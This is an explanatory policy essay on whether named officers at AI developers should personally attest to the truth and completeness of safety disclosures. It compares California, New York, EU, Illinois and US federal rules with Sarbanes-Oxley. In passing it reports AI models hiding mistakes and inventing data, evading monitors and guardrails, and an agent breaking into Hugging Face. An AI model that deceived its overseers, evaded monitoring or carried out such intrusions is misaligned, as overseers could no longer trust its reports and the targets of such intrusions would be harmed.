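# Officers' signatures and personal liability for AI developers' safety disclosures

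## What an officer's signature is meant to change

An officer's attestation is a signed statement in which a named executive vouches for something a company tells the public or a regulator. The best-known example is in the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, proposes a similar duty for companies that develop AI. Laws increasingly require the most advanced of these companies, the "frontier" developers, to make safety disclosures, which tell the public or a regulator about a model's risks, tests, safeguards and incidents. Usually only the company is accountable for what those disclosures contain.

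Suppose a large developer is about to release a model in California. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, it must publish a transparency report that sets out the model's uses, the company's risk assessments and their results. Many companies call this report a system card. The staff have run twenty tests of whether the model will help a user break into a computer network. The safeguards held in nineteen and failed in one, but the published report lists only the nineteen.

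Months later the state's attorney general learns of the twentieth. If the omission counts as a violation, the state can seek up to $1 million from the company, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But one team ran the tests, another drafted the report, lawyers trimmed it and a committee approved it, and no individual signed a public statement that the list was complete.

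### What the signatory vouches for

An attestation can cover up to three claims: that a disclosure is true, that it is complete, and that working controls stand behind it. The officer who signs is the signatory. ("Certification" is the word in some statutes, Sarbanes-Oxley among them.)

A disclosure is accurate if what it contains is true and not misleading, and complete if it leaves out nothing material. The invented report may well be accurate line by line, since the model did pass the nineteen tests, but it is still incomplete. The two qualities overlap, because a true sentence can mislead through what the writer left out. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, struck a pedestrian. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) recount in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that Cruise publicly suggested the car had stopped on impact and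 did not disclose that it had then dragged her roughly 20 feet. The full account came out only after California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permit.

A fact is material if it is important enough to change a reasonable reader's judgment. Some such filter is unavoidable. In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, such as hiding mistakes and inventing data, and described them as an initial set rather than a comprehensive account of known issues (Anews, 2026, *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI models exhibiting ‘misaligned’ behavior*). The same month Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got past monitors and guardrails. Most of the results were not public, and none of the incidents was known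 to have caused tangible harm.

No officer could sign for a report that listed every one of those incidents in useful detail, and few readers would finish it. An officer could sign a statement that the company had left out nothing that mattered, but that requires a test of what matters. One of OpenAI's criteria for disclosure would work as that test. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures*, OpenAI aims to publish behaviour that "challenges a claim in a published safety assessment". The failed twentieth test meets that criterion if the report makes any general claim that the safeguards work.

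### Pledges, audits and liability for harm

Public argument about AI companies' accountability often runs an attestation together with three other things.

| | Who makes the statement | Subject | Question for an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A company or its executives | Future conduct | Did the company keep it? |
| Attestation | A named officer | Facts on the day of signing | Was it true and complete that day? |
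| Auditor's opinion | An outside body | Whatever the auditor examined | Did the examination support it? |
| Liability for harm | Nobody need make one | Damage that a model or its maker causes | Is the developer legally responsible for the damage? |

Executives can sign a pledge without vouching for any fact. On September 29, 2026, Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang signed a White House accord on AI, along with President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists its four points: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. None of the signatories stated that such controls were already working at his company. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI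 Accord*. Companies have failed to keep earlier promises. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, although critics said the company had committed to publishing such reports in agreements with the US government and at an international summit.

American securities law also treats predictions differently from statements of fact. King, Roman and Janvier, lawyers who write on AI disclosures, describe a statutory safe harbor under which a court must dismiss claims based on protected forward-looking statements. "We will test every model before release" is forward-looking, but "We tested this model, and these are all the material results" is a statement of fact that can already be false when an officer signs it.

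An auditor's opinion does deal in facts, but the auditor is outside the company and sees what the company shows. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and requires audit reports to set out their scope, results and supporting documentation, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Developers need not obtain an audit. Auditors find it hard to stay independent when the developer is also their customer. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An audit and an officer's signature address different problems, because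 an auditor has less reason than the company to hide the twentieth test but is less likely than an officer to know that it took place.

Liability for the harm itself does not depend on any statement. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks that its agents had carried out, CalMatters reported. A bipartisan group of US senators has pressed to make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A developer could disclose the failed test in full, release the model anyway and owe damages when somebody uses it to break into a hospital, even though the officer's attestation was true. An officer could also sign a false report about a model that never hurts anyone.

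### Who pays for a false report

Under entity liability, the company is responsible for the false or missing statement and pays any penalty. Under personal liability, a named individual is responsible and may have to pay their own money, lose the right to hold office or, in criminal cases, go to prison. A law can impose both.

SB 53's penalties fall on the company. The attorney general may sue for them, but private parties may not. Lawmakers also softened the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly's analysis, they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

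Such a fine may not sway the person who decides what to publish. The Act counts a developer as "large" if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. An officer who owns 1 per cent of the shares bears about $10,000 of it. If there is a one-in-ten chance that someone discovers and proves the omission, the officer's expected cost is $1,000. The officer can weigh that against whatever they gain from launching on time and without an awkward headline. Tsetis (2026), in *Giorgos Tsetis: no one is personally accountable for AI*, makes the same complaint without the arithmetic, calling company fines "just another line item" while executives may stand to make billions.

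Defenders of entity liability argue that companies can discipline their own people. After a fine, the board can withhold a bonus from the executive responsible or dismiss them, and it knows far better than a prosecutor who that executive is. This argument is fair when the omission was one employee's shortcut. It is much weaker when the company as a whole gained from the omission, when the executive responsible would also do the disciplining, or when that executive left before the facts came out.

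A second objection is that executives already face personal suits. Pao and colleagues write that investors sued General Motors, Cruise and several executives over Cruise's technology and the accident, and that a federal court let key claims go ahead in March 2025. The court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the gaps wide enough for the investors to plead both falsity and scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind. But the investors' claim was that they had been misled as investors, and people endangered by a model have no such claim if they own no shares in its maker.

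Company liability also affects who speaks in a dispute. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said that extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked such autonomy. A spokesperson defended that finding by citing proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts, though OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Whether or not the watchdog's claim is correct, a duty to attest would have forced a named officer to decide before the release whether proxy tests were enough to sign for that finding.

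### Deterrence, inquiry and tracing

A signature could improve a disclosure in three ways, and each answers a different account of how the twentieth test went missing.

If the officer knew about the failure and preferred to leave it out, the signature has to work by deterrence, by making the officer fear a penalty. In the simplest model, an officer omits a bad result when the personal gain *b* exceeds *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that someone discovers and proves the omission and *L* is what the officer would then lose. Personal liability raises *L* from the officer's small share of a company fine to an amount that hurts, provided that the company or an insurer does not pay the penalty instead. If deterrence is at work, published reports will start to include bad results that staff had already recorded, and will include more of them where the penalty is heavier or detection more likely,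 while a signature with no penalty behind it should change very little.

Fear of punishment for lying doesn't help when the officer doesn't know about a failure. In that case, the signature has to prompt the officer to ask, before signing, what the testers found, who decided which results to include and what nobody tested, and then to set up controls so that the answers arrive every time. Tsetis, who co-founded a food supplement company, writes from that experience that "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't on the list", and that a leader in this position makes sure to hear about problems early, before they are played down on the way up. This is one founder's recollection, and he now invests in Anthropic and xAI. The exposure he describes was also more for harmful products than for false statements. Pao and colleagues recommend, on purely defensive grounds, that companies adopt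 the related habit of documenting the factual basis of each AI-related claim before making it.

If signing led officers to inquire, people inside the company would learn things they had not known. Staff would find problems missed in earlier releases, drafts would change after the signatory's questions, and some launches would be delayed because an answer was not ready. A count of reported failures cannot show this, because it also rises when models get worse. The dated record of questions and answers is better evidence.

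The problem may instead be that nobody can work out afterwards what happened. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that AI developers' opacity about testing and governance makes it hard to verify safety claims or to establish liability once harm occurs. If an officer has signed a disclosure, investigators know whom to ask first, and that person has a strong reason to have kept the relevant papers. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification. A signature does not provide either by itself. Other duties can also create useful records. Pao and colleagues explain that a new Connecticut law requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymized internal reports of catastrophic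 risk, which a plaintiff could use to argue that the company knew of the risks.

If tracing works, investigators will establish who knew what faster, and more cases will end in a finding about a person, including findings that clear the signatory. The first reports under such a law may be no better. Tracing improves later reports mostly by raising *p*, the chance of proof, which strengthens deterrence.

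### Fuller or more guarded disclosure

All of this supposes that a worried signatory adds what was missing. There is another way to lower the risk of signing something false, which is to say less that anyone could check. Consider three versions of the sentence about the network tests:

- "The model's safeguards held in nineteen tests of network intrusion."
- "The safeguards held in nineteen tests of network intrusion and failed in one; we changed a filter, and they then held in nine of ten repeat runs."
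- "We evaluated the model for cyber risk and judged its safeguards appropriate."

A nervous officer would not want to sign the first version after learning of the twentieth test. Either of the other versions would fix the problem, and the vague one is safer to sign.

Courts and lawyers already give companies reasons to prefer vague statements. In the Cruise case, as Pao and colleagues describe it, the company had called its cars both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". The judge held that investors could not sue over "fully driverless", which reasonable people would have taken to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. "Level 4" is defined in an engineering standard, so the court could measure the claim against that definition and let that part of the suit proceed. The lawyers therefore advise companies that plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements,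 because a court is less likely to measure it against a definition. An officer whose own assets were at risk would have more reason than a company to follow this advice.

An officer could also avoid liability by arranging not to know about problems. If the attestation covers only what the officer knew, a test that nobody ran or a result that stayed in a team's chat channel creates no risk for the officer who signs. The rule could therefore lead some officers to stop asking questions, even if it prompts others to ask them.

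Personal liability could therefore lead to fuller disclosure or to more guarded disclosure, and reasoning alone can't establish which. Much depends on the wording of the attestation. An officer who attests only to accuracy can satisfy the duty by deleting sentences, but one who attests to completeness takes a risk with every deletion. A statute that lists what a report must contain, down to the number of tests run and failed, also leaves less room for vagueness. To measure the effect, researchers would need to check how many of the material results in a company's own records appear in its published report, and in how much detail, and then compare companies whose officers sign with companies whose officers sign nothing. The length of reports would not show the effect, because cautious lawyers can add pages as easily as they cut them.

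## What AI developers must disclose now, and who answers for it

California and New York both list what an AI developer's transparency report must contain. Neither state requires an officer to sign the report, and only the company can be fined if it is false. The European Union also fines the company, but far more heavily. In 2024 California's lawmakers passed a bill that would have required an officer's signature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Lawmakers had already dropped a provision that would have exposed the signatory to a perjury charge.

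### California and New York

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, shares much of its wording with California's SB 53. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As in California, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have the most extensive duties.

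A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles models that only its own staff use. It must also explain how the company protects its model weights, the numerical values that training produces and that a thief could copy.

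Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model that states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The word "summaries" leaves some room for argument. In the invented case of the twenty network tests, the developer could claim that a sentence about the nineteen successes was a fair summary, and the state could reply that leaving out the only failure made it misleading.

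New York bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Like SB 53, the Act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If the person who drafted the report had never heard of the twentieth test, that person acted in good faith, but the company still has to explain why it was reasonable to publish a list of results without checking it against the testers' records. The law gives the company a reason to check, but it doesn't make any particular person responsible for doing so.

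Some information never reaches the public. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The New York State Legislature exempted both kinds of report from the state's freedom-of-information law. It also defined incidents narrowly, so the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts only if it results in death or injury.

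Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator can see a redaction and ask about it, but can't tell from the published page that the twentieth test is missing.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. The Act gives private parties no right to sue over a violation.

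In New York, a large developer must file a separate disclosure statement before it can operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's addresses, its main owners and three contacts, who receive the government's inquiries but do not vouch for anything. These contacts are the only individuals the developer has to identify as its representatives. The state's Department of Financial Services, which houses the office that will run the Act, prescribes the statement's form and could perhaps require a signature on it. The department already requires the top executive and the security chief of the financial companies it supervises to sign an annual cybersecurity filing. However, a signature on the disclosure statement would not cover the transparency report.

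### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois has its own frontier-safety law, SB 315. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has co-written a federal bill that would override such state laws. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related statutes.

Much of what the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose goes to a regulator, not to the public. The maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to send the AI Office a model report before release, setting out its risk assessment and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

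In the code, "signatory" means a company. The code asks each company to assign responsibility for systemic risk to particular people, including senior managers. This could help an investigator identify who was responsible, but it does not require that person to state that the model report is true. Because the code is voluntary, it could not make them personally liable for a false report.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies if a developer answers a formal request from the Commission with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer that answered such a request with only the nineteen successful tests could therefore be fined for giving incomplete information, even if every line were accurate.

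A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $600 million, 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. An officer who owns 1 per cent of the shares would bear about $6 million of it. At the one-in-ten chance of discovery assumed earlier, the officer's expected cost rises from $1,000 to $600,000. This is a serious argument against personal liability, because a legislature that wants executives to feel the penalty can raise the company's fine instead. The argument is weaker for a salaried head of safety who owns few shares, or for an officer who expects to sell before anyone discovers the omission.

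### SB 1047 and the threat of perjury

Senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its June version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. Each year the developer would have sent a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, a certification that it had complied with the law, signed under penalty of perjury by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The Division would have reviewed the certifications and published a summary of its findings.

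Among other things, the officer had to swear that the developer could shut the model down promptly, had given the Division a copy of its safety protocol, and had put senior staff in charge of carrying the protocol out. An officer could check most of these three claims in an afternoon.

Other duties depended on judgment. The developer had to implement all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices and guidance from government bodies. Its protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent unreasonable risk. The developer could not train a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Competent engineers could disagree about whether a developer had met any of these duties, but the officer had to certify compliance with all of them.

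Under the bill, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" for a safer model by certifying under penalty of perjury, before training began, that the model would not come close to having a hazardous capability. This meant predicting the capabilities of a model that did not yet exist, but the California Legislature included a clause for honest mistakes. A developer that got the prediction wrong in good faith still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full requirements.

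Opponents concentrated on the threat of prison. Some, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that an honest mistake would not be perjury, and he was right, because perjury in California covers only statements that the speaker knows to be false. But the critics' concern had some basis, since an officer who signs a broad certificate of compliance can't be sure that a prosecutor would believe, after a disaster, that they had sincerely thought the remaining risk was reasonable. This is much less of a worry for an officer who certifies that twenty tests took place and one failed.

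An earlier draft required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The June amendments eased that requirement to reasonable assurance, defined as less than full or practical certainty. In August, lawmakers removed the perjury clause, leaving only civil penalties. They also dropped the Frontier Model Division and required developers to send the annual statement to the attorney general instead. The chief technology officer or a superior still had to sign the statement, which also had to describe how the signer had verified compliance and what materials they had reviewed.

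This last version was an attestation without a personal criminal penalty, so it would have relied more on inquiry and tracing than on deterrence.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to the officer's signature, so the veto is poor evidence that such a duty is politically impossible. Wiener still left the signature out when he wrote SB 53 the following year.

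### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require outsiders to sign. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party.

The bill sorts developers by their finances over the previous three years. A large developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report. Large developers must also publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers must hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

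The transparency report must include information on each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results. Section 4(e) forbids a developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in the report, or to knowingly convey a false impression, about any subject the report must cover. The ban on false impressions could apply to the nineteen-test report even though each line is accurate. As in California and New York, a statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is exempt.

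The word "knowingly" makes this rule weaker than New York's, under which a careless falsehood can be a violation because the exemption protects only statements that were reasonable. Section 4(e) doesn't cover careless falsehoods, so its exemption has little effect, since it is hard to imagine a developer making a statement in good faith while knowing it to be false.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill also does not specify whose knowledge counts, leaving the question to the courts. The testers knew about the twentieth test, but the drafter did not. A court might treat the testers' employer as knowing whatever its staff know, or it might require the government to show that somebody involved in writing the report knew it was wrong. An officer's attestation would narrow the question to what that officer knew on the day of signing.

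The government might do better to argue that the report was incomplete than to rely on section 4(e). The bill penalizes any violation of section 4, and the duty to report on each assessment does not depend on what the developer knew. The developer could answer that the twenty tests were parts of one assessment and that it had reported the overall result. Requiring developers to report the number of tests and failures would prevent that defense.

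The developer pays up to $1 million per violation, and Section 4 does not make officers liable for any of it. Each day that a violation continues counts as another violation. If a court accepted that a false report keeps violating the law until it is corrected, 90 days would cost the developer up to $90 million.

Two people outside the developer must sign. The lead auditor signs the yearly audit report to certify its results. At the verification organization, the lead partner must certify that each assessment report is accurate and omits no material information, that the organization was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations. This is close to what an officer would sign under an attestation law, but the lead partner vouches for the organization's own report and depends on records that the developer supplies. The organization has a right to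 see unredacted materials, yet nobody at the developer has to certify that it handed over everything relevant. If the testers never filed a material result where the organization would look, the partner could honestly certify a report that omits it.

A very large developer must respond to each assessment with its own report to the government. The U.S. House of Representatives bill is stricter here than in section 4(e), because a material misrepresentation or omission carries the $1 million penalty even if the developer did not act knowingly. A careless falsehood that would not be punishable in the public document can therefore be punishable in this report. Again, only the company pays the penalty.

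Individuals could be prosecuted under the part of the bill that would let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying the order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and Rep. Trahan's office says wilful violations would be crimes. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer. An executive might therefore go to prison for keeping a suspended model running, but would face no penalty under section 4 for approving a false transparency report. The office's summary of the whole bill does not mention a signature by a developer's officer.

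As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. This would very probably prevent a state from requiring an officer to attest to a transparency report.

On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later. An attestation duty would be much more likely to survive under that version, though this would depend on how the bill defines "more protective", and Trahan had not released the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI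 systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. None of these accounts mentions a duty on officers.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). It will lapse if it has not passed by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends and Democrats take control of both chambers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu of California, one of the incoming Democratic leaders, is writing a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. The Trahan revision and the Lieu bill are both unfinished, so advocates of requiring an officer's signature could still ask for it in either.

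Lieu's existing proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems they offer to others. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast reported that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Under these definitions, an officer could probably have signed a truthful statement that the company had reported every covered incident, even if it had left out the Hugging Face breach.

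### The White House accord and a certificate in Illinois

The six executives who signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026 made a pledge about what their companies would do. An attestation would have stated what the companies had already done, for example that a named team had checked the controls in August and found two that did not work. An investigator could check that statement against the August records. If a company never appoints the auditor that the accord calls for, its executive has broken a promise but did not misstate a fact on the day of signing.

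An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), has the opposite weakness, because the statement of fact it requires is trivial. A developer would not be liable for critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for this exemption by agreeing to let a federal agency examine its models. It would then have to file a certification with the state's attorney general.

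The certification would attest only that the company had made such an agreement. It would not cover what the federal agency found or whether the developer's own report was complete. A materially false statement or omission in the certification would violate the Act, but the bill names no officer to sign it and sets no penalty for the violation.

A drafter might copy the way the bill makes protection from lawsuits depend on disclosure, which gives a company that wants the protection a strong reason to publish. If the protection also required an officer to attest that the report omitted nothing material, and lapsed if that attestation proved false, the company would want its officer to check carefully. As written, SB 3444 has no separate ban on false statements in the transparency report. A developer that left out the twentieth test could still claim the protection, and an injured person would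 have to persuade a court that the report was not a proper summary of the results.

| Law or bill | Main disclosures | Who signs | What counts as a false statement | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Framework, transparency report, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | No officer | Materially false or misleading, unless in good faith and reasonable | The developer, up to $1 million per violation |
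| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | No officer | Same as California | The developer, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Technical documentation, model reports, serious incidents | Companies sign the code | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, given intentionally or negligently | The developer, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
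| California SB 1047, June 2024 version, never law | Annual certification of compliance, incident reports | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | For perjury, a statement the officer knows to be false | The officer by prosecution, the developer by civil penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Framework, transparency report, audit and verification reports, incidents | Lead auditor and the verifier's lead partner | In the transparency report, a knowingly inaccurate statement or false impression | The developer, up to $1 million per violation per day |
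| Illinois SB 3444, a bill | Protocol, transparency report, certificate of a federal agreement | No named person | In the certificate, a material falsehood or omission | No penalty in the bill |

### How complete current disclosures are

Lawmakers wrote these duties partly because they thought voluntary disclosure had fallen short. In the RAISE Act's opening findings, the New York State Legislature credits the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry practice, but concludes that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information.

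The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly comparison by academic researchers, supports that conclusion. It scores developers out of 100 on whether they publish particular facts about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be because the researchers added new questions and scored several companies for the first time. The gap between IBM and the lowest scorers is harder to explain this way, because all of these companies faced the same questions and IBM could answer nearly all of them.

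These scores predate SB 53, so they cannot show what the law has changed. They also cover more than safety disclosure, because a company can lose points for not disclosing its training data or computing power. And the researchers can score only what a company makes available to them. If a developer published a clear account of the nineteen tests and left out a twentieth, it would get credit for reporting its results, and the researchers would have no way to discover the omission.

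So there is a baseline for how much developers publish, but none for how much they know but leave out. The new laws will help only a little. New York's rule that developers keep redacted text for five years would let an investigator recover what a company removed from a report, but not what it never included. Finding those omissions would require comparing the report with the testers' own records. To learn whether signatures worked, a legislature would need that comparison for reports from both before and after the duty to sign began.

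### What the officers of listed companies already sign

Officers at several of the largest developers already sign attestations, though not about safety. Because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are listed in the United States, their chief executives and finance chiefs sign a Sarbanes-Oxley certification with every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that bring relevant facts to the people who prepare the report. The signers include Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who both also signed the White House accord.

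A system card is not part of a quarterly report, so the officers' certification doesn't normally cover it. If the company describes its AI safeguards in the report itself, the certification does cover that description. But the standard is whether a fact would matter to an investor. One failed network test is unlikely to change an investor's view of a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, even if it would matter a great deal to a hospital that the model could help someone attack. The officers who sign may also have little involvement in the testing. The head of an AI laboratory inside a listed company probably knows more about the twentieth test than the finance chief does, but securities law doesn't require the laboratory head to certify anything.

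OpenAI and Anthropic grew through private investment, so their officers did not have to certify periodic reports to investors. Before a company lists its shares in the United States, its principal officers and a majority of its directors must sign the registration statement for the shares. Its chief executive and finance chief must then certify its regular reports. A listing would therefore give a developer's top officers a personal stake in what it tells investors about AI risk, and would oblige the company to build procedures for collecting that information. Extending those procedures to system cards would cost less than building new ones. But without a separate duty to attest, the company could keep detailed test results out of its investor filings and decide whether to include them in a document that no officer has to sign.

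## Writing the statement to be signed

The missing twentieth test makes an officer's attestation false only if the attestation covers it. An officer who attests that the report lists every test has made a false statement, but one who attests only that every sentence in the report is true has made no claim about a test that the report doesn't mention. American regulators already prescribe signed statements for listed companies, factories and banks, and a legislature could borrow from their wording.

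### Four things an officer can attest

Besides truth, completeness and working controls, some proposals for AI would have the company attest that it followed its own frontier AI framework.

| The officer attests that | What this catches | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| The text is true | An invented or misreported result | A failed test that the report never mentions |
| Nothing material is missing | A known failure that the drafters left out | A test that nobody ran, or a result that the officer can argue was immaterial |
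| The controls work | Results that regularly fail to reach the drafters | A single lapse or a deliberate omission in a system that generally works |
| The company followed its framework | A required test that staff skipped | A weak or vague requirement, or one that the company has since deleted |

Truth is the easiest of these to check, because an investigator can compare a sentence in the report with the company's records. An attestation about controls describes a system, so it can be true even when the report is wrong. Suppose the testers normally enter their results in a database that the drafters work from, but one engineer mentioned the twentieth result only in a chat message. The officer could still honestly say that the database had worked well all year.

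Still, the officer has to find out how results travel through the company before signing that statement, which may reveal failures they would otherwise never have heard about. The framework attestation is also useful because it covers tests that should have been run but weren't. A statute could combine all four.

### The wording of existing certifications

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has six numbered paragraphs for the chief executive and finance chief to certify. In the first, they certify that they have reviewed the report. In the second, each officer certifies that, based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading. The certification about omissions is much narrower than a promise of completeness, because it covers only the facts readers need to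 understand what the report already contains.

The third paragraph is broader. The officers certify that the financial information "fairly present[s]" the company's condition in all material respects, so figures that are individually true but misleading together would not meet the standard. A drafter could ask an AI developer's officers to certify that a report fairly presents a model's known risks. But accountants have detailed rules for presenting a company's finances, and no comparable rules exist for presenting a model's risks.

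In paragraphs four to six, the officers certify that they are responsible for internal controls, that they designed the controls so that material information reaches them from others in the company, and that they evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report. They must publish their conclusions and note any significant changes to the controls since the evaluation. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small the sum, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

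These paragraphs make up for some of the weakness of the second, which has a knowledge qualifier and so would be true even if the chief executive had never heard of the twentieth test. The fourth paragraph would still be false if the company had no procedure for telling the chief executive about failed tests.

Environmental law uses a shorter statement. *Permit applications*, a US regulation on air pollution permits in the eCFR, requires a responsible official to certify, "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry", that the document is "true, accurate, and complete". An official who made no inquiry therefore can't honestly sign.

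"Complete" has a fairly definite meaning because the same regulation lists what an application must contain. These contents include all emissions of regulated pollutants, the equipment that controls them and the calculations behind the figures. An applicant can leave out the details of some activities too small to matter, but must still name those that are exempt because of their size or production rate. An applicant that discovers an error or a missing fact must promptly correct the application.

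An AI law could treat tests the same way. It could require a full account of the important ones and a single line for each of the rest, so that readers would at least know those tests took place.

The signatory of a water permit document must adopt a set text word for word, so a company's lawyers cannot negotiate the wording. According to eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports*, the signatory certifies that staff prepared the document under the signatory's direction or supervision, following a system designed to ensure that qualified people gather and evaluate the information. After asking either the people who manage the system or those who gathered the information, the signatory declares the information true, accurate and complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief". Finally, the signatory acknowledges that knowing violations can lead to a fine or prison.

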